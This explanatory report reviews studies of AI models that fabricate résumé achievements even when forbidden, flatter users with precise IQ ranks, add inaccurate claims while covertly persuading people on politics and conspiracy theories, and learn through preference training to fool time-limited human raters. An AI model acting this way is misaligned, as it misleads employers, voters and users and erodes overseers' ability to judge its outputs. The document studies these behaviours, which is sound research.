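In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts most influenced how extreme and certain people's political views became, while validation most influenced how much they enjoyed the conversation. "Top 2 percent" looks like a fact and is also a compliment, so it might make praise both more believable and more enjoyable. Research on precise numbers also suggests that an exact rank would make the chatbot seem more confident. But a very high rank could make some users suspicious, especially if they already know their IQ.

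A direct test would need replies with the same tone and length that differ only in the praise and the number. The wording below is made up. "Top 37 percent" corresponds to an IQ of 105.

| Version | Core of the reply | Separate praise | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise only | "You reason clearly and think independently." | Yes | None |
| Praise and high rank | "You reason clearly and think independently. You are in the top 2 percent." | Yes | High |
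| High rank only | "You are in the top 2 percent." | No | High |
| Modest rank only | "You are in the top 37 percent." | No | Modest |
| Refusal | "I can't estimate your rank from our conversations." | No | None |

Comparing the two versions with praise would show what the high rank adds. Comparing the two that give only a rank would show how much of the appeal comes from the rank being high. If people preferred the modest rank to the refusal, that would suggest they value a definite answer even when it is not especially flattering.

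The test would also have to measure belief separately from enjoyment, because the participant who wanted an exact number liked the estimate without entirely believing it. Researchers could ask people to estimate their own percentile before the conversation and again a week later. A higher second estimate would suggest that the rank had changed how they saw themselves, even if they had said at the time that they didn't take it seriously.

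## Résumés rewritten by AI gain unsupported achievements

Employers read résumés without seeing most of the evidence behind them. In an April 2025 survey of 1,000 recent job applicants by the insurer Hiscox, 53 percent said they had used AI to help create their CVs, according to Onrec's *1 in 2 job applicants use AI tools to help write CVs*.

Suppose an applicant asks a chatbot to improve the line "handled support tickets" and gets back "cut response time by 35 percent." The new line is true only if response times fell by that much and the applicant caused the fall, but the original line gives no evidence of either.

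Takano's *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) measured how often a model makes unsupported changes of this general kind. It also tested two remedies, prohibiting such changes in the prompt and having a person check the draft.

### Ten résumés with known contents

Takano used ten synthetic résumés with no names or contact details. Each came with a claim sheet that listed every claim separately and labelled it by type, such as skill, credential or metric. An absence list contained plausible items missing from the résumé, such as a certification, a software tool or a level of proficiency in a language. A checker could use these lists to compare every statement in a rewritten résumé with a complete record of what the original supported.

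Each résumé was paired with two job advertisements. The applicant met about 75 percent of the requirements in one and about 45 percent in the other. Every advertisement also contained a trap, a plausible requirement that the applicant did not meet.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, rewrote the résumés under three conditions:

- **Ordinary prompt.** The instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited invention.
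- **Written prohibition.** The prompt also told the model not to add unsupported facts, upgrade qualifiers, present experience as belonging to another field or cover up gaps.
- **Human check.** The model used the ordinary prompt, and a reviewer then corrected the draft against the claim sheet.

Each condition produced 60 rewritten résumés, three for each of 20 pairs of résumé and job advertisement. The system then used each rewritten résumé to write interview questions and give feedback on answers, so an invented achievement could become the premise of a question. The published results cover only the résumés.

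A model judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, checked each output for unsupported claims and sorted them into invented identities, items from the absence list, dropped qualifiers (such as "basic" before a skill), altered claims and new claims. To test the judge, Takano assessed 20 outputs by hand. The two agreed on 17, and after rechecking the other three, Takano concluded that the judge had been right on 18 of the 20. Takano checked only whether an output contained any unsupported claim, so the test gives little evidence of how accurately the judge counted them.

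### The prohibition and the human check

| | Ordinary prompt | Written prohibition | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with at least one unsupported claim | 96.7 percent | 50.0 percent | 75.0 percent |
| Unsupported claims per output | 6.80 | 0.92 | 2.82 |
| Original claims kept | 97.6 percent | 99.2 percent | 99.4 percent |
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 4.91 | 4.77 | 4.86 |
| Match to the job (1 to 5) | 4.88 | 4.55 | 4.75 |

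With the ordinary prompt, 58 of the 60 outputs contained unsupported claims. The judge found 408 in total, 237 of them entirely new. In six outputs, the model invented a name for the applicant.

The prompt's written prohibition reduced the number of unsupported claims by 86 percent. The rewritten résumés no longer invented identities or dropped qualifiers, and they kept nearly all the original claims. But half of them still contained at least one unsupported claim. Of the roughly 55 unsupported claims that remained, 40 were new material, which the prompt had explicitly prohibited. If the study's rate holds for real résumés, an applicant who sends one rewritten this way has about an even chance of sending an unsupported claim.

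For the human check, the model wrote a fresh set of drafts with the ordinary prompt. These had 6.88 unsupported claims each, almost the same as before, and the reviewer cut this to 2.82. How many the reviewer caught depended on the kind of claim:

| Kind of unsupported claim | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | 6 | 0 | 100 percent |
| Item from the absence list | 47 | 14 | 70.2 percent |
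| Altered claim | 94 | 34 | 63.8 percent |
| Dropped qualifier | 22 | 10 | 54.5 percent |
| Entirely new claim | 244 | 111 | 54.5 percent |

A plausible invented duty is harder to spot than an invented name in a résumé that should have none, because it resembles the real duties around it. Review also reduced the share of drafts implying that the applicant met the trap requirement from 47 percent to about 2 percent (one of 57), probably because its last step was to check every requirement in the advertisement. With the written prohibition, about 5 percent of outputs implied that the applicant met the trap requirement.

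Takano, who designed the study and knew that the advertisements contained traps, was the only reviewer, so the results cannot show how well other people would do. Takano suggests that they are a lower bound, because software could help a reviewer by highlighting changes from the original. But the claim sheet was already a large advantage, and a recruiter who has only the finished résumé would probably miss more.

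The prohibition did better than the human check in the table, but the difference between 50 and 75 percent was not statistically significant. Takano did not test the two together. If a reviewer removed the same share of each kind of claim as in the human check from the outputs written under the prohibition, about 0.4 unsupported claims per output would remain. The true figure could be higher, because claims that still appear despite the prohibition may be harder to spot.

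Takano also ran the ordinary prompt on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, once for each of the 20 pairs. It produced unsupported claims in 18 outputs (90 percent), an average of 4.65 per output. None had an invented identity, but this is weak evidence of improvement because, at the older model's rate of one in ten, 20 outputs would contain no invented identities about 12 percent of the time. The newer model fell for 10.5 percent of the traps, compared with 47 percent for the older model. Takano did not test the newer model with the prohibition, so the results don't show whether it would have followed the rules more closely.

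### How many of the claims were numbers

Takano does not report how many of the unsupported claims were numerical. The 60 outputs from the ordinary prompt contained 81 altered claims, a category that includes inflated metrics as well as exaggerated roles and responsibilities. New figures could also be among the 237 entirely new claims. The judge could put the line about response times in either group, as a distortion of "handled support tickets" or as a separate achievement.

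The study also allows a rough upper limit on how many altered claims were inflated metrics. The two sets of outputs from the ordinary prompt contained 175 altered claims across all ten résumés. In the same outputs, Takano counted 84 alterations of role or scope in the four résumés of people with two specialties, such as law and translation-related work. If the 84 are part of the 175, at most 91 altered claims were inflated metrics, or about 11 percent of all 821 unsupported claims. The real number is probably lower, because the other six résumés must have had some altered roles too. No similar limit can be calculated for new claims.

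The same analysis suggests that AI adds more unsupported claims of every kind to the résumés of people with varied careers. Their résumés gained 7.92 such claims per output, against 6.12 for the others. AI altered role and scope most often when the two specialties were furthest apart. But there was only one résumé at each distance, so other differences between the résumés could explain the pattern.

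### Why invention raised the scores

Résumés from the ordinary prompt had the most unsupported claims and also the highest average usefulness score, 4.91 out of 5. A model judge scored usefulness on match to the job, specificity and readability, without considering accuracy. The clearest difference was in match to the job, where the ordinary prompt scored 4.88 and the prohibition 4.55, a statistically significant gap. If the usefulness score is a plain average of the three, this gap accounts for about 0.11 of the 0.14 difference in overall usefulness.

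Takano's explanation is that the model invented qualifications the advertisement asked for. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of invention, because the prohibition also stopped the model from presenting experience as belonging to another field, and some of that rewording might have been fair. The human-checked résumés scored 4.75 for match, which Takano describes as recovering some of the match without the baseline's fabrication. But they still contained 111 new unsupported claims, which may have raised their score. The scores were bunched near the top of the scale, and nobody compared them with human ratings.

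Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, had three open-weight models rewrite real résumés, all from before ChatGPT, for jobs in eight occupations. As a stand-in for automated screening, Pappalardo measured how similar each résumé was to the job posting. Rewriting raised the similarity, but the original résumés did not support 37 to 74 percent of the rewritten sentences. When Pappalardo replaced or removed the unsupported content, nearly all of the gain in similarity disappeared.

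Removing the unsupported content did not restore the original order of the applicants. In a pool of 20, a single rewrite replaced more than half of the original top five. Without the unsupported content, it still displaced more than a third of them. Wording alone can therefore change who reaches the top of a list, even when an employer verifies every claim.

Screening models also respond to how closely an application matches the job. For *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them. Letters from some models consistently scored higher, partly because they were closer in meaning to the advertisement. The largest average advantage was 0.45 points on a ten-point scale when the scoring models were given only the letter, and 0.12 when they were also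 given the candidate's CV. Each candidate's CV was the same whichever model wrote the letter. A CV rewritten by a model would have been a less reliable guide to the candidate.

A number may not raise a résumé's score in a screening system. In *The AI-generated resume crisis is breaking hiring* (Caldwell, 2026), Neha Jain, who works on an AI résumé tool, says that a line about leading a software migration and cutting latency by 40 percent can score about the same as a bare list of the relevant keywords. If so, the percentage would matter mainly to human readers, who may take an exact figure as a sign that somebody measured it.

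Caldwell's article also describes a résumé that a software engineer's screening system had flagged as AI-generated. Nearly every point under the most recent job included a metric, and two sections gave conflicting figures for what seemed to be the same piece of work. The engineer thought it would outscore an honest résumé because it matched the job description closely. This is one anecdote in a magazine published by a company that sells hiring services, but it shows that a reader can catch invented numbers without the applicant's records if the numbers contradict each other.

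### Rules that target invented metrics

A rule against invented claims can seem to work because nobody counted the ones it failed to prevent. *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) tested several safeguards on 25 synthetic résumés. Without safeguards, three models averaged 2.48 to 5.36 detected errors per résumé. With written rules alone, GPT-4.1-nano produced no detected errors at its least random setting. Takano's result was much less encouraging. It came from a different model at a more random setting, but the difference in how the two studies looked for errors may matter more.

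Indukuri and Agrawal's example of a fabricated metric is "Reduced API latency by 90%", added to a job description that contained no performance figures. They consider such claims the hardest kind to detect. But their fabrication detector checked only for changed company names and job titles, so it would have missed this example. Its result of zero errors therefore doesn't show whether the rewritten résumés contained invented percentages.

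One of their rules required the model's numbers to be "realistic for the time period". A model could follow this rule and still invent a believable figure, such as "cut response time by 35 percent". A rule against numbers that are absent from the original résumé would prohibit this, although Takano's results suggest that a model would not always obey.

Another approach is to keep newly generated text out of the work history. *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking* (Abhinav, 2026) describes a system that searches an applicant's older résumés and career records for relevant experience. If it finds too little, a model can write suggestions, under instructions not to invent employers, roles or performance metrics. The applicant can read these suggestions separately, but the system keeps them out of the entries for specific employers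 and out of the finished résumé.

Abhinav tested the system on one person's career and nine job advertisements. For the six jobs similar to the person's past work, searching the older records raised a simulated screening score by an average of 7.8 points. The largest gain, from 59 to 82, came from old data analysis experience that the current résumé had left out. For two jobs in unfamiliar fields, the score fell by 8 points. The system invented no company names in 18 runs, but Abhinav did not report a count of invented metrics. The system would also treat any exaggerations in an old résumé as evidence.

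### Applicants as checkers

Outside an experiment, the applicant is usually best placed to check a rewritten résumé, but many might not correct it. In the Hiscox survey, 37 percent of applicants said they would leave in embellishments that an AI tool had added. A 2025 survey covered by HR Dive found that 31 percent of the people who had lied in their applications had used AI to write their résumés, and that AI tools had suggested fake accomplishments to some applicants.

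People also exaggerate without AI. GCheck's *93% of Job Seekers Lie During the Hiring Process* (2026) reports that 59 percent of 1,500 recent job seekers had inflated the impact or scope of earlier jobs. Half had used AI to tailor a résumé to a job whose requirements they did not fully meet. GCheck sells background checks and Hiscox sells insurance to recruiters, so both companies benefit if employers worry about dishonest applicants. The surveys don't show how many of the exaggerations were figures or how many a model suggested.

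Even an honest applicant may struggle to check a number. Someone who handled support tickets knows whether they managed a team or hold a certificate, but may never have seen figures for response times. They may remember that responses got faster and accept "35 percent" as a reasonable estimate, although the model had no data to base it on.

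## Political persuasion by chatbots that supply many factual claims

A chatbot arguing about politics can make more than twenty factual claims in a short conversation, often about things the user has never looked into and so can't check from memory. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, measured how such conversations change opinions and how many of the chatbots' claims are accurate.

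Their three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The 42,357 people who took part were all adults in the UK, and some took part more than once, which brings the participant count to 76,977. Each person rated a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot and rated it again. The chatbot had instructions to win support for a set position without revealing that goal. The 707 positions included reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 and reducing immigration. A control group chatted about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

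The 19 models ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B, a very small open model, to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies. A basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. An "information" prompt told it to present new facts, research findings and specific studies. Others called for storytelling, appeals to moral values or careful listening.

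The basic prompt moved opinions by 8.3 points on average compared with the control group, and the information prompt by 10.6. Between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o. Effects of similar size have been found outside Britain. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a related experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which chatbots moved people roughly 10 points towards a candidate they had favoured less.

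### Counting and checking the claims

The researchers used GPT-4o to list every checkable claim in the chatbots' messages, excluding common knowledge, which produced 466,769 claims. They then used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). 81 percent of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

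Two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 of the messages by hand. Their average results correlated with the model's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. The fact-checkers agreed less closely with each other about accuracy (0.67), which shows how much judgment the task involves. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the more accurate models in the study, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the method worked on the models that made the most errors.

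The count covers claims of every kind, so a statement that another country has tried a policy counts the same as an exact percentage. The researchers do not report how many claims contained numbers. Inaccurate claims are also not necessarily fabricated.

### More claims, more persuasion, less accuracy

The researchers assigned each chatbot's strategy at random, so they could compare the strategies fairly. For each strategy, they averaged the number of claims per conversation and the opinions afterwards. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, and each extra claim corresponded to about 0.3 points. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight strategies in each comparison, the plausible range ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all combinations of model, prompt and training, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

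This establishes that the information prompt persuades people, but not that the claims themselves are the reason. The prompt also told the model to cite experts, explain complex points simply and answer common misconceptions, any of which might help. But the pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the claim counts with participants' own ratings of how much they had learned, which supports the role of information.

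The last of the three experiments shows what happened to accuracy:

| Model | Prompt | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Information | 10.9 | 84 percent | 10.4 |
| | Other | 2.9 | 90 percent | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Information | 22.3 | 72 percent | 15.5 |
| | Other | 8.3 | 82 percent | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Information | 27.8 | 62 percent | 15.4 |
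| | Other | 9.4 | 78 percent | 11.8 |
| Grok-3 | Information | 35.3 | 45 percent | 11.8 |
| | Other | 13.0 | 73 percent | 9.0 |

With all four models, the information prompt increased the number of claims and the change in opinion but reduced accuracy, although it did not ask for false information. One possible explanation is that a model runs out of well-known facts and adds less reliable claims, but the study did not test this.

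Other ways of making the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. In one, the researchers built a reward model that predicted changes in opinion instead of raters' approval. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 raised persuasion by 3.5 points and lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

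The one exception was training open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made the models' claims more accurate by 4.9 percentage points but didn't make the models noticeably more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. The chatbots would make 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate (30 percent), compared with 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16 percent), in the average conversation.

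The accuracy figures for individual models are rough. With the information prompt, 56 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate in the second experiment and 72 percent in the third, although both used the same set of issues. The paper's warning that GPT-4.5 was less accurate than the much older GPT-3.5 rests on the second experiment, where GPT-4.5 scored 70 percent across all prompts and GPT-3.5 scored 83 percent. In the third, GPT-4.5 scored 81 percent.

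The researchers suggested that AI might out-persuade even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later compared AI with competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found AI more persuasive.

### Whether false claims persuade more than true ones

If persuasive chatbots make more false claims, the false claims might be what persuades people. They might also be a by-product of making so many claims. To separate the two, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted the average change in opinion in each condition from two counts:

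change = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

In this equation, an accurate claim is associated with a change of b points and an inaccurate one with a change of b + c. If inaccurate claims were more persuasive, c would be positive. In the third experiment, b was 0.31 and c was −0.30, so accurate claims were associated with a change of about 0.3 points each and inaccurate ones with almost no change. In the second, b was 0.49 and c was 0.14, but that value of c could be due to chance. None of the experiments showed an advantage for inaccurate claims.

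The negative values of c do not prove that people recognize false claims, because the researchers did not assign true and false claims at random. A weak model may both make more mistakes and argue badly. In the first experiment, which included many small models, the equation implies that each inaccurate claim lowered support by more than two points. Those models' poor writing is a more likely cause of the drop than their errors.

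Grok-3 is another example of this. With the information prompt, it made about 19 inaccurate claims per conversation (its number of claims multiplied by its error rate), compared with about 6 for GPT-4.5, but it moved opinions by 3.7 points less. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that a newer Grok model was the least persuasive and Claude models were the most persuasive.

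The second experiment tested fabrication directly by having some participants talk to a version of Llama-3.1-405B whose prompt told it to make up evidence, data and research findings whenever this would persuade better than the truth. This prompt changed opinions by 0.7 points less than the ordinary information prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instruction hardly changed the model's output. The share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points. At about nine claims per conversation, the average for the information prompt in that experiment, that is one extra inaccurate claim in every four or five conversations. The result suggests that permission to invent claims did not make this model more persuasive, but it is little evidence of how well invented claims persuade.

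### Anthropic's earlier result

An older study seemed to show that invention helps. In Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), 3,832 people took part, some writing arguments and others rating their agreement with a claim before and after reading one. The 56 claims concerned less familiar issues, such as rules for AI companions and ethics in space exploration. Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words using four prompts:

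- a compelling case for someone who is undecided or opposed
- an expert writer's mix of emotional, logical and ethical appeals
- convincing logical reasoning
- a "deceptive" argument, with freedom to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall. Anthropic took this as a sign that people may not check the information they read.

However, the deceptive prompt was also the only one of the four that mentioned facts, statistics or sources. Its arguments may have been more persuasive because they appeared to contain more evidence, whether or not that evidence was false. The Llama test avoids this problem because both of its prompts asked for evidence and only one allowed the model to invent it. In that test, the advantage disappeared. The Anthropic study also differs in that it tested single messages from earlier models, only three people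 rated each argument, and most ratings stayed the same or rose by one point on a seven-point scale.

### Chatbots with permission to lie

Invented evidence might matter more when little real evidence supports a claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Chatbots then argued for or against it, and were allowed to lie in either case. An automated check rated 91 percent of the theories false.

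In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically significant. About 27 percent of the relevant claims were false when the chatbot promoted a theory, compared with 12 percent when it opposed one. Participants rated the promoting chatbot's arguments higher and said it gave them more new information. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects on belief.

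The researchers then told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. False claims in favour of the theories fell from 23 to 6 percent, and the increase in belief fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points. The effect of arguing against the theories hardly changed.

The drop was partly because the model refused to promote the theory, or argued against it, in about 15 percent of conversations. When it did argue for the theory, its effect on belief was 64 percent as large as before. False claims may therefore have accounted for about a third of the original effect, but the new instruction could also have made the arguments more cautious in other ways. A chatbot can also mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

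More falsehood did not reliably mean more persuasion here either. In the last experiment, the chatbots had explicit permission to invent evidence:

| Model | False claims when promoting a theory | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41 percent | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82 percent | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89 percent | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 percent | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Among the three models that mostly complied, the one with the fewest false claims had the largest effect. The models differ in too many ways for this result to show that accuracy helps, but it does not fit the idea that each added fabrication makes an argument more persuasive.

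### Facts, length and exact figures

A message with more claims is usually longer, and length alone might impress people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts* with chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories people believed. The standard chatbot lowered belief by 10.9 points, while one told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument lowered it by only 3.8 points.

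Another version had instructions to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words and made 17.7 claims per conversation, compared with 1,226 words and 26.2 claims for the standard version, yet lowered belief by 13.8 points. The experiment could detect only large differences, so it does not show that brevity helps. But if each claim added 0.3 points to the effect, as in the British experiments, making 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced it by about 2.6 points. A reduction that large looks unlikely, because plausible effects ranged from 1.5 points worse than the standard version to 6.9 points better. Extra claims may add little past a certain number, at least on this subject.

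Neither research team varied the numbers alone. In *Just the Facts*, the version without facts also lacked reasoning, and the British information prompt changed the whole style of argument. People take extra digits as a sign of confidence, so "34.7 percent" might persuade better than "about a third" in a political conversation, but these experiments did not test this. A test would need to keep the argument and its length the same and change only whether each figure is exact or rounded, and true or false.

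### What remains after a correction

After the chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that it had misled them. A second chatbot then rebutted the false claims one by one. One participant's belief that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour started at 49 out of 100, rose to 99 after the misleading conversation and fell to 10 after the correction.

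In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The researchers conclude that the corrections more than undid the effect of the false claims.

Comparing belief with its starting point may overstate how well the correction worked. People who heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second. Those who heard false claims and then a correction finished 6 to 10 points higher than that group. Some of the false claims' influence may have survived, although the correction addressed specific claims and might have been less persuasive than a full argument against the theory anyway. The researchers measured belief immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether it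 rose again later.

Such a thorough correction is unusual outside an experiment, and weaker ones may have much less effect. Hackenburg and colleagues told participants at the end of their sessions that an AI had written the messages to persuade them and that such systems can be inaccurate, but did not list the false claims. More than a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested disclosure with people who chose a book after talking to a chatbot. Learning which products were sponsored made them only 1.2 percentage points less likely to keep their choice in one condition and 3.2 in another.

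In *Beyond Detection* (2025), an AI system wrote explanations of whether claims were true. When it wrongly called a false claim true, readers became more likely to believe and share the claim. These mistaken explanations could also weaken the effect of a correct fact-check from Snopes, even when readers saw the two side by side.

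## Human raters and fabricated evidence after preference training

Preference training can teach a model to repeat what raters mistakenly approve, such as an invented figure. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. The study is an early one on Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and other researchers have since found serious problems with the training setup.

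### Correctness, approval and the reward model's score

Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways to score an answer:

- true correctness, as experts without a time limit or a full set of tests would judge it
- human approval, which is the verdict of an individual rater with limited time
- the training score, which comes from a reward model or another automatic stand-in for raters.

Suppose a chatbot says a city has 2,611 independent cafés when the real number is 1,900. A hurried rater may approve the answer, and a reward model trained on such ratings may score it highly. Training the chatbot on those scores then makes similar answers more likely. Correctness improves only as far as the raters and the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

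Sometimes a model raises its score in ways people easily notice. One older summarisation model exploited an automatic measure by writing barely readable summaries. Wen and colleagues looked for a more harmful outcome, in which high-scoring answers also fool people.

### Errors that raters overlook

Earlier research had shown that raters miss factual errors, especially in confident text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark errors in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models, and asked other crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. This analysis covers only the errors that crowdworkers noticed.

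To estimate how many factual errors crowdworkers missed, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write in a confident or a cautious tone, and checked a sample of the texts themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for confident texts. The crowdworkers also thought the cautious texts had more errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found that they had fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

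Such errors can be hard to notice when they involve quantities. In one published example, Cohere's Command 52B model gave a sloe gin recipe with 500 grams of sloes per litre of gin. When told to sound authoritative, it gave half a cup, which is far less fruit. Both recipes look normal, so a rater who saw only one would have to look up another to question the amount.

Texts that seemed more assertive got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness raised the ratings or whether better answers sounded more assertive. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which had been through RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same level of quality. This is weak evidence that the training was responsible, because the models differ in other ways. Two of the three researchers worked for Cohere, which makes Command, the less assertive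 model.

### Three minutes to check an argument

Wen and colleagues used questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read. For each question, the model had to choose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one and argue for its choice.

The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate existing answers and arguments. They then gave it preference training with one of two reward models. The task-specific one had learned from people's judgments of arguments about reading passages. The general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

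The 35 raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The researchers had hired 45 people and dropped those who made too many mistakes in a practice round, particularly those who agreed with every argument. Raters saw the passage, the question, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For 250 questions, they judged answers the model gave before and after preference training, without knowing which version had written each one.

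A second experiment used programming problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The training score depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, rather than on a reward model.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
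| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0 → 65.1 percent | 46.7 → 70.2 percent | 29.6 → 47.9 percent |
| Raters' decisions that were wrong | 42.9 → 58.5 percent | 40.8 → 48.2 percent | 31.3 → 45.7 percent |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance.

Overall approval rose much less than approval of wrong answers, partly because correct answers did not benefit in the same way. If c is the share of answers that are correct and t is the share of those that raters accept, then

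approval − error rate = c × (2t − 1)

About half of the model's answers to the reading questions were correct. The figures in the table therefore imply that the share of correct answers that raters accepted fell by about 10 points after training with the task-specific reward model and rose by about 2 points with the general one. Training the model made raters worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and did not simply make them agree more often.

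The rates for wrong answers come from about 100 questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With so few questions, an increase of 24 points has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. But a few gullible raters probably don't explain the increase, since more than 70 percent of all raters made more mistakes after training with either reward model. They also used the full three minutes in both cases.

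The researchers also trained models to maximise true correctness. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. On the reading questions, raters often chose "unsure" because the arguments were unconvincing. This suggests that the flawed training score was part of the problem. However, the correctness score also gave the model no credit for its arguments, so the comparison changed two things at once.

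### How the model's evidence changed

Llama-2-7B fabricated evidence both before and after preference training. The evidence it fabricated before training was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and raters found the later fabrications more convincing. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with examples but don't count the fabrications, so their results don't show that training made them more frequent. The model also became better at choosing real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer, and at arguing consistently for one answer.

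In the programming experiment, the researchers tried to detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing on the model with preference training, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. A detector that works on planted errors may therefore miss errors that a model has learned to make convincing through preference training.

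### Which statistics were invented

In one example from the paper, the model was asked what redirecting funds to open access journals, which are free to read, could do. Before preference training, it wrongly answered that publishers would have more money, and supported this with a general argument without figures. Afterwards, it gave the same wrong answer with two quotations full of figures. A rater agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

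Most of the quoted text is real, although Wen and colleagues present these statistics as fabricated. The first quotation, which makes up about 70 percent of the quoted words, matches word for word the opening of the economics chapter in Peter Suber's book on open access.

| Figure in the model's argument | In Suber's chapter? |
|---|---|
| Research spending brings social returns of 50 percent | Yes |
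| OA increases access and efficiency by 5 percent | Yes |
| OA would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy | Yes |
| OA would add $16 billion a year to the US economy | Yes |
| OA would raise Australia's GDP by $25.8 million a year, or 0.03 percent | No |
| The Australian government spent $10.3 billion on research in 2008 | No |

The second quotation, which contains the Australian figures, does not appear in the chapter. The quotation credits the GDP estimate to "Robert Kiley and colleagues", whom the chapter never mentions. Suber discusses a study of Australia at that point, but reports that the benefits of open access were 51 times greater than the costs.

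The invented figures also conflict with each other. If $25.8 million were 0.03 percent of Australia's GDP, the economy would be worth $86 billion, but in 2008 it was worth about $1 trillion. A rater could have caught this without the passage, but only by knowing the size of the economy and doing the division.

The real figures do not support the answer either, because they describe gains to national economies, not to publishers. The same chapter suggests that publishers' profit margins would shrink. In the published example, the model adds almost no reasoning to connect the quotations to its answer. The rater did not say which statistics were convincing, so the real ones may have mattered as much as the invented ones. A rater who checked only the first quotation would have found it in the passage and might then have trusted the second.

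### A reward model that could not see the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. Without the reading passages, they could not check the argument against the text.

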